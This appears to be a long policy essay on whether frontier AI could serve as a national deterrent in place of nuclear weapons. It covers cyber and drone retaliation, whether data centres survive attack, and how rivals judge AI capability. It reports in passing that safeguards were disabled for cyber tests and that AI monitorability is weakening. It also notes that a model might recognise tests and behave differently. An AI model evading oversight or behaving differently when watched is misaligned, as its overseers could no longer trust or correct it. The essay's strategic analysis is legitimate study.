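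In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), Joseph Nye argued that nuclear deterrence is a misleading model for cyber deterrence because it aims at total prevention. He thought crime was a better model, since governments reduce it without abolishing it. He added that a state can punish a cyberattack by other means, such as sanctions or military force. This is a good defence of cyber deterrence as a policy, but it doesn't support the claim that AI could replace nuclear weapons, because rivals who hold back for fear of being bombed are deterred by the bombs rather than by AI.

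Generous and colleagues also warn that AI may make attacks harder to trace, and an aggressor that expects to escape blame has no reason to fear punishment. Ynet's *Iran suspected in cyberattack on US water systems* (2026) reported suspicion of Iran in the water attacks but no definitive attribution. Difficulty in tracing attacks matters a great deal for sabotage and perhaps for biological weapons, but much less for an invasion, because the invading army is easy to identify.

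### Drones and economic disruption

Massed autonomous weapons would kill people directly, which most cyberattacks don't. AI wouldn't make drones' explosives any stronger, but it could let thousands of drones find targets and coordinate without a human operator for each one or a radio link for the defender to jam.

About 16,000 drones, each carrying 50 kilograms of explosive, would have to get through to wreck the same area as one nuclear warhead equal to 100,000 tonnes of TNT, a fairly typical size today. This is a rough estimate, based on the area a blast wrecks growing with roughly the two-thirds power of its energy. The drones would also leave no fallout and be less likely to start a firestorm.

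A large state could build that many. Russia launched more than 16,000 long-range drones at Ukraine in 2025, but Ukraine stopped most of them and went on fighting. AI might help a larger share get through, but it would also help defenders shoot them down. Either way, the damage builds up over days or months, as in a conventional bombing campaign, which gives the attacker time to adapt, negotiate or win first. Jervis thought nuclear destruction was frightening in large part because it was so fast.

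Economic disruption spreads more widely and kills fewer people. A state might use AI to interfere with payments, shipping or financial markets, and could cause losses equal to a large share of a year's output. But output recovers, and when two economies trade heavily, much of the harm comes back to the state that caused it. Nye calls this entanglement and counts it as a reason not to attack. It also makes a threat of economic retaliation less believable, because the retaliating state would hurt itself, although a government facing conquest might no longer care about that.

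A country that hosts the best models could also cut a rival off from them. The loss would probably not last long, since Generous and colleagues judge that open models are not far behind the leading commercial ones.

### Would the models carry out the order?

A missile doesn't decide whether to attack its target, and its crew practises launching it for years. By contrast, a state that planned to retaliate with AI agents would have to trust them to attack the right systems and no others, and to stop when told.

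Security tests in the summer of 2026 gave reason to doubt that a model would stay on its target. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during the tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. In a war, a model that strayed beyond its target could attack a neutral country's hospitals because it was wrong about whose network it was in.

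A model could also refuse to carry out an attack. AI companies build in safeguards against destructive cyberattacks, so AISI had to disable them for its tests. A government could also disable them or train its own version, but it could never rehearse the operation against the real target. Running thousands of copies of a model wouldn't remove the risk of failure, because they share the same faults and may all make the same mistake.

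A deterrent threat includes a promise that the harm won't come if the rival holds back. A state can't easily make that promise about agents that get into real systems during peacetime tests. Unreliable models would arguably frighten a rival more, since Avey's explanation of the nuclear peace relies on leaders' fear of losing control. But the danger of an accident would also fall on bystanders and on the state itself every day, whether or not anyone was planning to invade.

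### Making invasion look hopeless

Deterrence by denial lowers *p*, the attacker's chance of success in the first-strike formula, instead of raising *D*, the harm the attacker would suffer from retaliation. Suppose the attacker would lose as much from a failed invasion as it would gain from a successful one. The defender then only has to convince the attacker that its chance of success is below 50%.

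This standard is far easier to meet, and AI can probably help most here. AI could help a defender spot an invasion force as it gathers, choose targets faster and direct more drones than it has pilots for. John Mearsheimer argued in *Conventional Deterrence* (1983) that states tend to attack when they expect a quick and cheap victory and hold back when they expect a long war of attrition. A smaller country that used AI to make a quick victory implausible would be much safer.

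But the invader would have AI as well. Whether the defence holds then depends on how the two sides' armies and models compare, and the models may change between the planning of a war and its start. In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that frontier AI could transform both attack and defence in cyberspace within months. If the balance can shift that fast, an attack that looks hopeless this year may look winnable next year. Waltz distrusted the close comparisons involved in conventional deterrence, and AI makes them even harder.

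Denial also limits what the attacker can lose. If its invasion fails, it loses an army and perhaps its government, but its cities are still standing and it can try again in ten years. If a few of the defender's nuclear warheads survive, the attacker risks losing its cities even if the invasion succeeds.

### Weapons that don't exist yet

A state can sometimes deter rivals with weapons it could build but hasn't. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Influence without Arms* (2024) studies countries such as Japan, Germany and Brazil, which have the technology to make nuclear weapons but have chosen not to. It finds evidence that this "nuclear latency" helps to deter, though it can also provoke conflict and arms races. Fuhrmann describes three ways latency can deter. A rival may fear that threatening behaviour will push the country into building a bomb. It may fear that the country will build one during a war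 and use it later. Or it may be unsure whether a war would stay non-nuclear.

Generous and colleagues in effect argue for AI latency. They reason that an enemy might find a way to disable America's existing deterrent, but could hardly block every alternative that an AI-driven search might turn up. They point out that AI has already sped up research. In an international contest to predict protein shapes, accuracy on the hardest cases rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. At that pace, matching the accuracy of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, would have taken until the 2070s. They also say that a team of half a dozen mathematicians might spend a million dollars developing one long-shot idea for breaking a code, while AI agents can generate and test a thousand candidate methods for a few hundred dollars.

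It's a serious argument, and AI has become much more capable since they wrote it in November 2025. They knew then of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but added that a country with one would keep it secret.

The argument works best for problems whose answers are easy to check. A computer can test a code-breaking method in seconds. No one can test whether a new weapon would devastate a country in this way, so the attacker and the defender would both be guessing.

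Building hardware also remains slow. Work on the first Columbia-class missile submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Generous and colleagues cite these delays to show why existing forces may fall behind. The same delays would hold up any new weapon that a state began to build only after an attack, unless it was entirely software. Generous and colleagues recommend preparing a wide range of options in advance, including some that the United States developed but never deployed. This would be more reliable than starting after an attack, but the state would then be relying on an arsenal, and they accept that preparing one could set off a destabilising arms race.

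The comparison with Fuhrmann's cases also fails because a rival thinking about AI latency has to fear a weapon that nobody can describe, whereas other states know what nuclear weapons Japan could build and what they would do to a city. Some leaders might find an unknown weapon more frightening than a nuclear bomb, but others will doubt that it would ever appear.

### How Chinese strategists frame it

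In Chinese military writing, the usual word for deterrence, *weishe*, also covers what Western theorists call compellence, the use of threats to make an opponent act. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's Academy of Military Science that appeared in English in 2005, describes *weishe* as both dissuading an opponent from doing something and persuading it of what it ought to do.

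Chinese strategists also tend to treat deterrence as the combined effect of many instruments, including nuclear, conventional, space and cyber forces. Michael Chase and Arthur Chan describe this approach in *China's Evolving Approach to "Integrated Strategic Deterrence"* (2016), a RAND study. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and Chinese authors call forces that rely heavily on AI "intelligentized".

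On these terms, "intelligentized deterrence" would be one more instrument in the set. It could succeed without threatening ruin, by persuading an opponent that it would lose a local war or by pressing it into a concession. AI can plausibly contribute to both. But China would still have several hundred nuclear warheads in reserve, so even complete success would not show that AI could protect a country without such weapons from an all-out attack.

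## Would AI retaliatory power survive a first strike and keep its value?

If frontier AI could ruin an attacker's country, the attacker would want to destroy that AI first, as Wohlstetter feared the Soviet Union would do to American bombers. To retaliate, a state needs the model weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model), enough computing power to run them, a network connection into the enemy's systems, and people to keep it all working. Some of these would survive an attack much better than others.

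### What a first strike could destroy

A model's weights are almost impossible to eliminate. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government could keep copies in a dozen vaults and embassies, and no attacker could be confident of finding them all. Because weights are so easy to copy, they are also easy to steal, and Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, thinks China very likely could steal an American model if it wanted to.

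But model weights can't be run without chips, and most of the chips are in large buildings that cannot move. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks 99 AI data centres whose computers have a combined power capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. The five largest are all in the United States.

| Site | Power for computers (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
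| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 |

These five have 28% of the power capacity of all 99 sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI computing power, though the share could be from 30% to 79%. The concentration is even greater by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

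An attacker would have little trouble finding large AI data centers. Epoch AI's staff identify them on commercial satellite images by their cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. Most of this equipment is outside the building, and wrecking it can stop the computers without damaging the chips. Modern War Institute's *Data center warfare* adds that the sites depend on local water and data lines.

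Networks and staff fall in between. An attacker could cut many of a country's undersea cables but would struggle to cut every satellite link and land route. A few dozen engineers could probably run a finished model, so killing or scattering a company's researchers would hamper its work on the next model more than its use of the current one.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iran attacked data centres in March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division, confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another drone had landed near a third, in Bahrain. Chan's *Iran's revenge* (2026) reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water from the firefighting did further harm. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE,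 Bahrain* (2026) describes the strikes as probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres.

AWS groups its data centres into zones so that if one fails, others nearby take over. This arrangement failed because attacks damaged several sites at once (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). Amazon later said that its Bahrain and UAE regions could not support customers' applications, and it stopped billing there (Tanna, *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in regional conflict*).

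Six months after the strikes, the Bahrain region was still effectively offline, and AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or surviving copies. So a few drones disabled two regions' computing for half a year, but permanently destroyed only the data that nobody had copied elsewhere. Iran said it wanted to find out how far the Bahrain site supported American military operations. AWS declined to comment, and outsiders don't know whether the strikes affected any military work.

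These were ordinary cloud data centres, much smaller than Colossus 2. Replacing a frontier site takes longer. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the largest take just under two years to go from empty land to operation, and Epoch AI allows about 150 days just to fit out a building that already has its roof. At Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt, a second Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion. These are peacetime figures and assume a steady supply of chips. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. A war around Taiwan could therefore stop the rebuilding altogether. A state would have to retaliate with whatever computing power survived the first few days.

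### What the survivor could still run

Quite a lot of AI retaliatory power might survive a first strike. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* models missile and bomb attacks on AI infrastructure and finds that an attacker would have to hit several dozen targets to delay its rival's progress towards superintelligence by a few years. The model measures delay, not retaliation, but it indicates the scale of attack required. Stanford HAI counted about 17 million H100-equivalents worldwide. If 72% of those were in the United States and an attack destroyed nine-tenths of them, about 1.2 million would remain. Estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) suggest that OpenAI used fewer than that to serve roughly a billion people in 2025.

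A retaliatory cyberattack would need far less computing power. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 to break into AISI's test network. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that is enough to rent five or six chips for that long. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one site in Inner Mongolia, China, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. On these numbers, a site that size could run nearly 15,000 such attacks at once, and could attempt one on every public water system in the United States within a week. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five, and breaking in is only the first step towards ruining a country. But a state doesn't need its largest data centres to retaliate, because running a finished model takes much less computing power than developing a new one.

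The survivor could also take over chips from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the top AI companies use only part of the world's AI chips. In the strike model, a government that gives nine-tenths of its surviving chips to its leading AI company almost cancels the delay caused by a combined attack on data centres and chip factories.

With enough sites, complete destruction looks very unlikely. If a country had 99 data centres and an attacker had a 90% chance of destroying each, independently of the others, about ten would survive on average, and the chance of losing all 99 would be around 3 in 100,000. Ten missiles facing the same odds would have a 35% chance of all being destroyed.

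Data centres can fail together, though, because many share a power grid. A cyberattack on widely used control software could also stop dozens at once. The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the country might do the same, although experts disagree about how much damage it would cause. Backup generators help while their fuel lasts, but Epoch AI notes that at the largest AI sites they increasingly fall well short of full power.

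Small countries most need a deterrent, but they would have the least chance of keeping one that relies on AI. The United States could lose dozens of sites and still retaliate, while a country with only three could lose them all in one night. By contrast, the small nuclear power Waltz imagined could hide its ten warheads.

### The submarine comparison

A missile submarine on patrol carries everything it needs except the order to fire.

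| | Missile submarine | Large AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Moving and hidden | Fixed and visible from space |
| Power | Its own reactor | Usually the grid, with limited backup |
| Route to the target | The missile flies there | Working networks at both ends |
| Staff | About 150 people on board | Technicians on site, specialists elsewhere |
| Effect of waiting a month | None on the missiles | The enemy can fix flaws and disconnect systems |

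Keeping a route to the target is harder than protecting the data centre. If the attacker disconnects its vital systems before striking, even a data centre that survives undamaged may be unable to reach them.

A submarine can also fire one missile and keep the rest as a threat, which gives the enemy a reason to stop. Cyberattacks, which *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* calls one-shot weapons, are much worse for this purpose. If a state uses a few and holds back the rest to bargain with, the enemy may learn from the first few how to stop the others.

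### What protection costs

Spreading chips across distant sites does little to weaken retaliation. Training a model this way is slow because the chips must keep exchanging results, but a finished model runs on small groups of chips that can work separately. The Gulf strikes suggest that the sites need to be farther apart than the zones of an AWS region, which are within 100 kilometres of each other. But each extra site needs its own power, guards and technicians, and gives spies another way in.

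Hardening data centres is expensive and gives only limited protection. Some companies are building server farms in bunkers meant to withstand nuclear attack, The Week's *Data centers* reports, which adds complexity and raises costs. The United Arab Emirates is also considering underground sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. But a 100-megawatt data centre gives off as much heat as 50,000 household heaters, and that heat must be removed. The cooling equipment and power lines would probably still reach the surface, where a drone could wreck them. The chips would survive in the bunker but might be unable to run when the order to retaliate came.

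A hidden reserve looks more likely to survive. At Colossus 2's efficiency, a reserve of 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 8 megawatts, roughly as much as a large factory, and cost around $320 million. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss sites below 100 megawatts. Its researchers estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, so large numbers of chips can evade official controls.

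The closest AI equivalent to a nuclear missile submarine would be a data centre on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a model underwater on 100,000 H100-equivalents. It finds that power and cooling would be manageable, but that connecting the chips and repairing them by hand would be severe obstacles. Only a rich state that put secrecy ahead of efficiency could overcome them, and even that state would probably do better to hide the chips underground or in a disguised factory.

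Repairs matter because one failed chip can halt a whole training run. Meta's engineers counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips in 2024. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. A reserve that only ran finished models would avoid most of this trouble, because a broken chip would disable only the small group of chips it belonged to. But full-scale exercises might reveal the reserve's location, and without them nobody could be sure that it worked.

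A state could also plant its attacks in advance. Malicious code already inside the enemy's power stations could be triggered by a signal even if the state's data centres had been destroyed. But the enemy may find the code first, or close the flaw that let it in. A state worried about losing its communications might program the code to act unless it receives a regular message to wait, but then a false alarm caused by something like a cut cable could start a war.

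### How long an AI advantage lasts

The United States still relies on Minuteman III missiles, which it first deployed in 1970, and newer Russian missiles have not made them less able to destroy Moscow. An AI cyberattack, however, has to get past defences that the enemy is improving with its own AI, so the ability to launch a successful one can become obsolete, as older battleships did when the *Dreadnought* appeared.

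AI progress in 2026 shows how quickly a lead can disappear. In March the ARC Prize Foundation launched *ARC-AGI-3*, a test made up of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. People could solve all of them, while frontier models scored under 1%. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The puzzles don't test military capability, but AISI saw a similar jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in its cyber tests.

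A government that had based its deterrent on the best model available in March would have had little idea by November whether the deterrent still worked. A rival could have used a newer model to search its own networks for the flaws the older one relied on. Before AI did much of this searching, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart estimated in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study of about 200 attack programs, that an unknown flaw and the program exploiting it survived for 6.9 years on average. If AI made defenders ten times as fast at finding flaws, the average would fall to about eight months.

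Computing power also loses relative value over time. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, today's largest site will have less than a tenth of the capacity of the largest site two years from now. A hidden reserve could still run as many attacks as on the day it opened, but the enemy would have far more computing power for defence.

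Old models remain useful, as the hackers of autumn 2026 showed with their cheap open ones. Utilities keep industrial equipment for decades, and a government doesn't fix its pumps and substations by training a better model. An ageing AI force could probably keep causing trouble for years, but its power to ruin a country would fade faster, since that depends on reaching the systems the enemy guards best and repairs first.

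A successful first strike would speed this up. The victim would have to defend itself and retaliate with the models it had on the day of the attack, and might lack the computing power to train better ones, while the attacker's models kept improving. Delay would therefore favour the attacker, and the victim would be under pressure to retaliate at once, even if it was still unsure who had struck or whether the war could be stopped.

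## Can a rival see AI capability clearly enough to be restrained by it?

Even an AI force that survived a first strike would deter only rivals who believed it could retaliate. Nuclear powers have had little trouble convincing each other that they can. Seismometers pick up underground nuclear tests, and satellites can count missile silos and bombers. The physics of a blast is well understood, so rivals know that a bomb that works in a desert will also work on a city. Waltz wrote of "easy calculations of what one country can do to another". Zatsepina (2026) takes up that phrase in *Waltzing into uncertainty* and asks whether AI makes the calculations harder.

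Frontier AI capability is much harder to see than nuclear capability. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture doesn't show whether the chips inside are being used to serve customers or to prepare an attack on a power grid. *Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, compares 24 military technologies on two points: how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Long-range missiles are easy to identify and have few other uses, so states have managed to verify limits on them. Cyber weapons and drones fall into what the paper calls a "dead zone", where inspectors would need such close access to learn anything useful that they would also see too much unrelated information. The paper is about arms control, but a state that wants to prove its strength faces the same problem, and frontier AI seems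 to belong in the dead zone too.

### What a test score proves

Most public evidence about AI capability comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Nobody can convert a benchmark score into an estimate of damage, such as days without electricity, the way an engineer can convert a warhead's yield into the area it would destroy. The score can also depend on the set-up, as GPT-6.2 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3. AISI's hacking tests are more useful to a general, but they measure whether a model can get into a test network, while a rival wants to know what would happen to its own.

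A demonstration should change a rival's mind less if a weaker state could easily produce the same result. The attacker in the earlier example puts the chance of catastrophic AI retaliation at 1%, so it needs to be 60% sure that its first strike will succeed. Suppose the defender then demonstrates results that a state able to ruin the attacker would certainly get, and that a state unable to do so would get half the time.

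| How often a state without the capability would get the same result | Attacker's new estimate of catastrophe | Confidence it needs in its first strike |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 2% | 71% |
| Once in a thousand | 91% | 99% |

A nuclear test belongs in the bottom row because a state without a working bomb can hardly fake the test. Benchmark scores and hacking exercises belong nearer the top because many models that couldn't ruin a country would also do well on them.

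### Reveal or conceal

A state could offer better evidence by showing exactly what it can do, but this may destroy the capability. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) starts from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will end all life if anyone attacks, but hasn't yet told anyone. Keeping it secret was a mistake, because the machine would have worked just as well if everyone had known about it. Many real capabilities, however, work only while they are secret. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring revealed it, the Soviets responded, and the United States took years to recover even part of the ability.

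A state can also announce that it has a secret weapon without giving details. This is easy, but the rival has little reason to believe the claim.

Scholars had mostly concluded that states have few reasons to reveal secret military capabilities. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020) argues that revealing them can help a state in a long peacetime competition, depending on whether it could replace the capability if the rival countered it and on how quickly and effectively the rival is likely to respond. Green and Long's earlier article gives an example of each extreme. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence, an American programme called CANOPY WING aimed to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The United States kept it secret because the Soviets could fairly easily have fixed the weaknesses it relied on. But after a Soviet fighter shot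 down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying. Other sources could replace those intercepts, and the Soviet air defence forces were too rigid to change their procedures quickly.

A prepared intrusion into a rival's power grid is like CANOPY WING, because it relies on a flaw that the rival can easily fix once it learns of it. A state therefore has the strongest reason to hide the attacks that would most frighten its rival.

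A state can more safely reveal its model's general ability to find new flaws. If the rival fixes one flaw, the model can look for another, and the rival can't fix flaws that nobody has identified. But the rival would learn only that the state is good at hacking. To prove that it could black out the rival's cities, the state would have to black out at least one. Nuclear powers didn't face this difficulty because they could test a bomb at home, and everyone could work out what the same bomb would do elsewhere.

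An unreleased model is somewhere in between. Its owner will probably replace it within a year, so keeping it secret is less valuable. But if the owner reveals it, rivals learn what is now possible, gain a reason to steal the weights, and strengthen their networks.

Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's work in *Article Review 145*, suggests getting around the choice by revealing what a weapon can do and hiding how it does it. The United States seems to have managed this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviets learn that stealth worked while allegedly feeding them false technical details, and in 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth.

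However, a force can look stronger or weaker than it is. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships carried their missiles and antennae visibly on deck, while American ships kept theirs inside the hull. The Soviet ships therefore looked more formidable, although the American ones were better.

### A model that outsiders could not test

In October 2026 OpenAI showed what a model could do without releasing it. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 722 mathematics manuscripts by the model, covering 372 families of results. Nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's "thinking" mode.

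Outsiders had seen one sign of this ability a month earlier, when OpenAI published the same model's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. But they could not have known the ability's range until OpenAI chose to tell them, and a company or government with a similar model could have kept it secret.

The proofs are unusually good evidence of AI capability. Many are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so a Chinese or Russian mathematician can confirm them without trusting OpenAI. A rival also cannot counter a theorem by learning about it. In these respects, the release resembles a nuclear test more than a benchmark score does.

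But the manuscripts show only that the model is good at mathematics. A military planner would also want to know whether it could disable air defences, and can't find out by reading the manuscripts or trying the model. An advisory group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study had asked AI companies in September to stop testing private models on hard problems, because this could create a "two-tier system" in which the companies get ahead of everyone else. It also asked them to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. A foreign government could use that information to estimate how much work of this kind a data centre could do in a week.

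### Can spies fill the gap?

If a state doesn't disclose its AI capability, rivals have to detect it themselves, and Arnold (2025) doubts that they can. His essay, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, responds to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that states should deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. For this to work, each side must notice when the other is approaching superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. Arnold fears that American officials might mistake China's stockpiling of chips for a national cloud service for a bid for dominance, or might miss a new kind of model altogether.

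One difficulty is knowing what to watch. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to count, but a better algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data could greatly increase capability without much change in any of them. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that cost considerably less to develop than its American counterparts and surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. The MAIM proposal also includes watching what a rival's AI scientists are doing, and Arnold would add talent, energy use and new algorithms. Counting chips is still useful for estimating how many copies of a model a state can run, but much less useful for judging how capable each copy is.

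Progress may also be too fast for a rival to respond in time. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes MAIM, recognises that AI could speed up its own development, but it treats spying on AI projects and sabotaging them as relatively easy. Arnold replies that in the fastest scenarios a breakthrough would take days or even minutes, leaving a rival too little time to notice it, confirm it and respond. Those scenarios are extreme, and an intelligence agency has a better chance if progress takes months. Even then, the model it is assessing may be out of date by the time it has written its estimate.

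A rival would also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American companies developing frontier models, some with several sites, and more companies in Europe. Lax security makes Western companies easier to spy on. Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate, but they often publish their models, which lets anyone test them. The MAIM paper predicts that AI tools will help with verification in the far future, once development needs fewer large data centres. Arnold objects that these tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late.

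Spying can cause a crisis. An agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal from the rival too, so the rival may not believe that the agent came only to observe. The superpowers tacitly tolerated some of each other's spying during the Cold War, which suggests that rivals could do so again. But Arnold notes that botched missions sometimes came close to causing a dangerous escalation. States may also spread false information to make their progress look slower than it is.

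Arnold still thinks MAIM could work with more indicators and clear thresholds for action. Using AI as a deterrent also makes capability harder to judge, because a state that fears sabotage wants to look weaker than it is, while one that hopes to deter an attack wants to look stronger. A rival that knows about both motives can't take either boasting or silence at face value.

### Owners are unsure too

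A model's owners may not know what it would do in a war. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. AISI's pre-release tests also indicate that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. If a model, unlike a warhead, could tell that it was being tested, its good behaviour in the test would be weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

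Secrecy makes this worse. Holmes notes that a weapon tends to underperform if its crews never practise with it in realistic conditions. Green and Long describe classified war games in which many players don't have access to all the relevant secret programmes. One American wargamer called the secret capabilities "magic pixie dust", because players had to trust that they existed and would work. Commanders who have to take their own side's AI on trust can hardly explain it convincingly to an enemy.

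A rival can deliberately add to the confusion about AI capability. Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, model a state that secretly interferes with an adversary's programme so that the adversary misjudges its own chances of success. They have in mind Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. A state could try something similar on an AI project by tampering with its training data or its tests. Even if no tampering had occurred, the project's owner would have to wonder whether it had.

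### Different readers, different conclusions

Even if the owner did know what its AI could do and published everything, rival governments might still interpret it differently. Zatsepina compares Russian and Western ideas of deterrence to show how much nuclear powers' thinking can differ. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back", and covers active measures taken in peacetime as well as threats of retaliation. Under its 2024 nuclear policy, Russia aims to keep an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of its response, while Western governments generally prefer to be clear. Russian military thinkers also write about "reflexive control", which means shaping what an opponent sees so that it makes the decisions Russia wants.

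An official trained in this tradition might treat a published AI evaluation as an attempt to manipulate Russia. Some Western analysts have also mistakenly assumed that Russia planned to exploit its advantage in low-yield nuclear weapons to leave Washington without a good reply, although Russian doctrine contains no such idea.

Zatsepina's article is conceptual and concerns AI that advises on nuclear decisions, so it doesn't show how Moscow would judge an AI arsenal. It does raise a difficulty for relying on one. Russia and the West disagreed about deterrence throughout the nuclear age, but they agreed on what a warhead would do to a city. With AI, they would still disagree about deterrence, and they would also have no shared understanding of the damage it could do.

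A demonstration of AI capability can impress a foreign military even if nobody meant it as a threat, but the AI's developer has little control over what the audience concludes. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, is an example. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's capabilities to American state power.

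### Making capability or restraint visible

Public testing by governments, which has already begun, is the most practical proposal for making capability visible. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* lists a shared understanding among governments, industry and the public as one of its aims. Regular tests by a body that doesn't sell models are better evidence than a company's announcements. But the Chinese government may not trust the British government's tests of American models, and the tests don't cover anything a military keeps secret.

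Patell and Guest consider the other half of the problem, which is how the United States could show that it would *not* use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They doubt that any country could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on everyone else. But they worry that a rival that expected the United States to gain one might attack first.

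A government can't prove its good intentions just by spending money. Suppose that avoiding a war is worth 10 to a peaceful government. An aggressive one gets the same 10 and also the chance to dominate its rivals later, worth perhaps another 50. The aggressive government would pay any amount the peaceful one would, so paying doesn't show which kind of government it is. Public promises are a little better, because breaking them damages a country's reputation. But a state that dominated everyone else might not care much about its reputation, and its leaders or their aims could change once it had that power.

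A more promising idea is to put something valuable at risk. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. Only an aggressive government would then lose them. But the loss would deter an attack only if it outweighed the gains from domination, and if the United States were strong enough to dominate its rivals, it might also be able to take the chips back.

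Patell and Guest suggest more modest steps for the near future, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how models should behave, and giving Congress more say over first strikes. One earlier bill defined a significant conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. An AI first strike might meet neither condition. New rules could also backfire if rivals took them as a sign that the Pentagon was about to get powerful AI weapons.

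Any stronger guarantee would require a rival to verify that America's known models couldn't or wouldn't help to attack it, and that America had no secret ones. To rule out secret models, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the country, which is the kind of intrusion that puts a technology in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals who doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that America would get one, since these rivals need less reassurance. But the same doubts make AI a weaker deterrent. If a state convinces its rivals that its AI could cripple their countries in retaliation, they will also wonder whether the AI could cripple their defences in a first strike. A missile submarine raises this worry much less, because it can destroy an enemy's cities without being able to disarm the enemy.

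## Does an uncertain AI advantage restrain states or tempt them to gamble?

Governments will often have to judge their own and their rivals' frontier AI on poor evidence. Some scholars think this is dangerous because each side can persuade itself that it would win a war. Others think it makes leaders cautious because few would risk their country on a system untested in war. Waltz took the first view of conventional war, citing 1914 and 1941. Whether that view applies to AI depends on how uncertainty leads to war.

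### Mutual optimism

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two states disagree about their relative strength. The political scientist James Fearon treated this as a bargaining problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because war is costly, some settlement should always leave both sides better off than fighting, and Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one.

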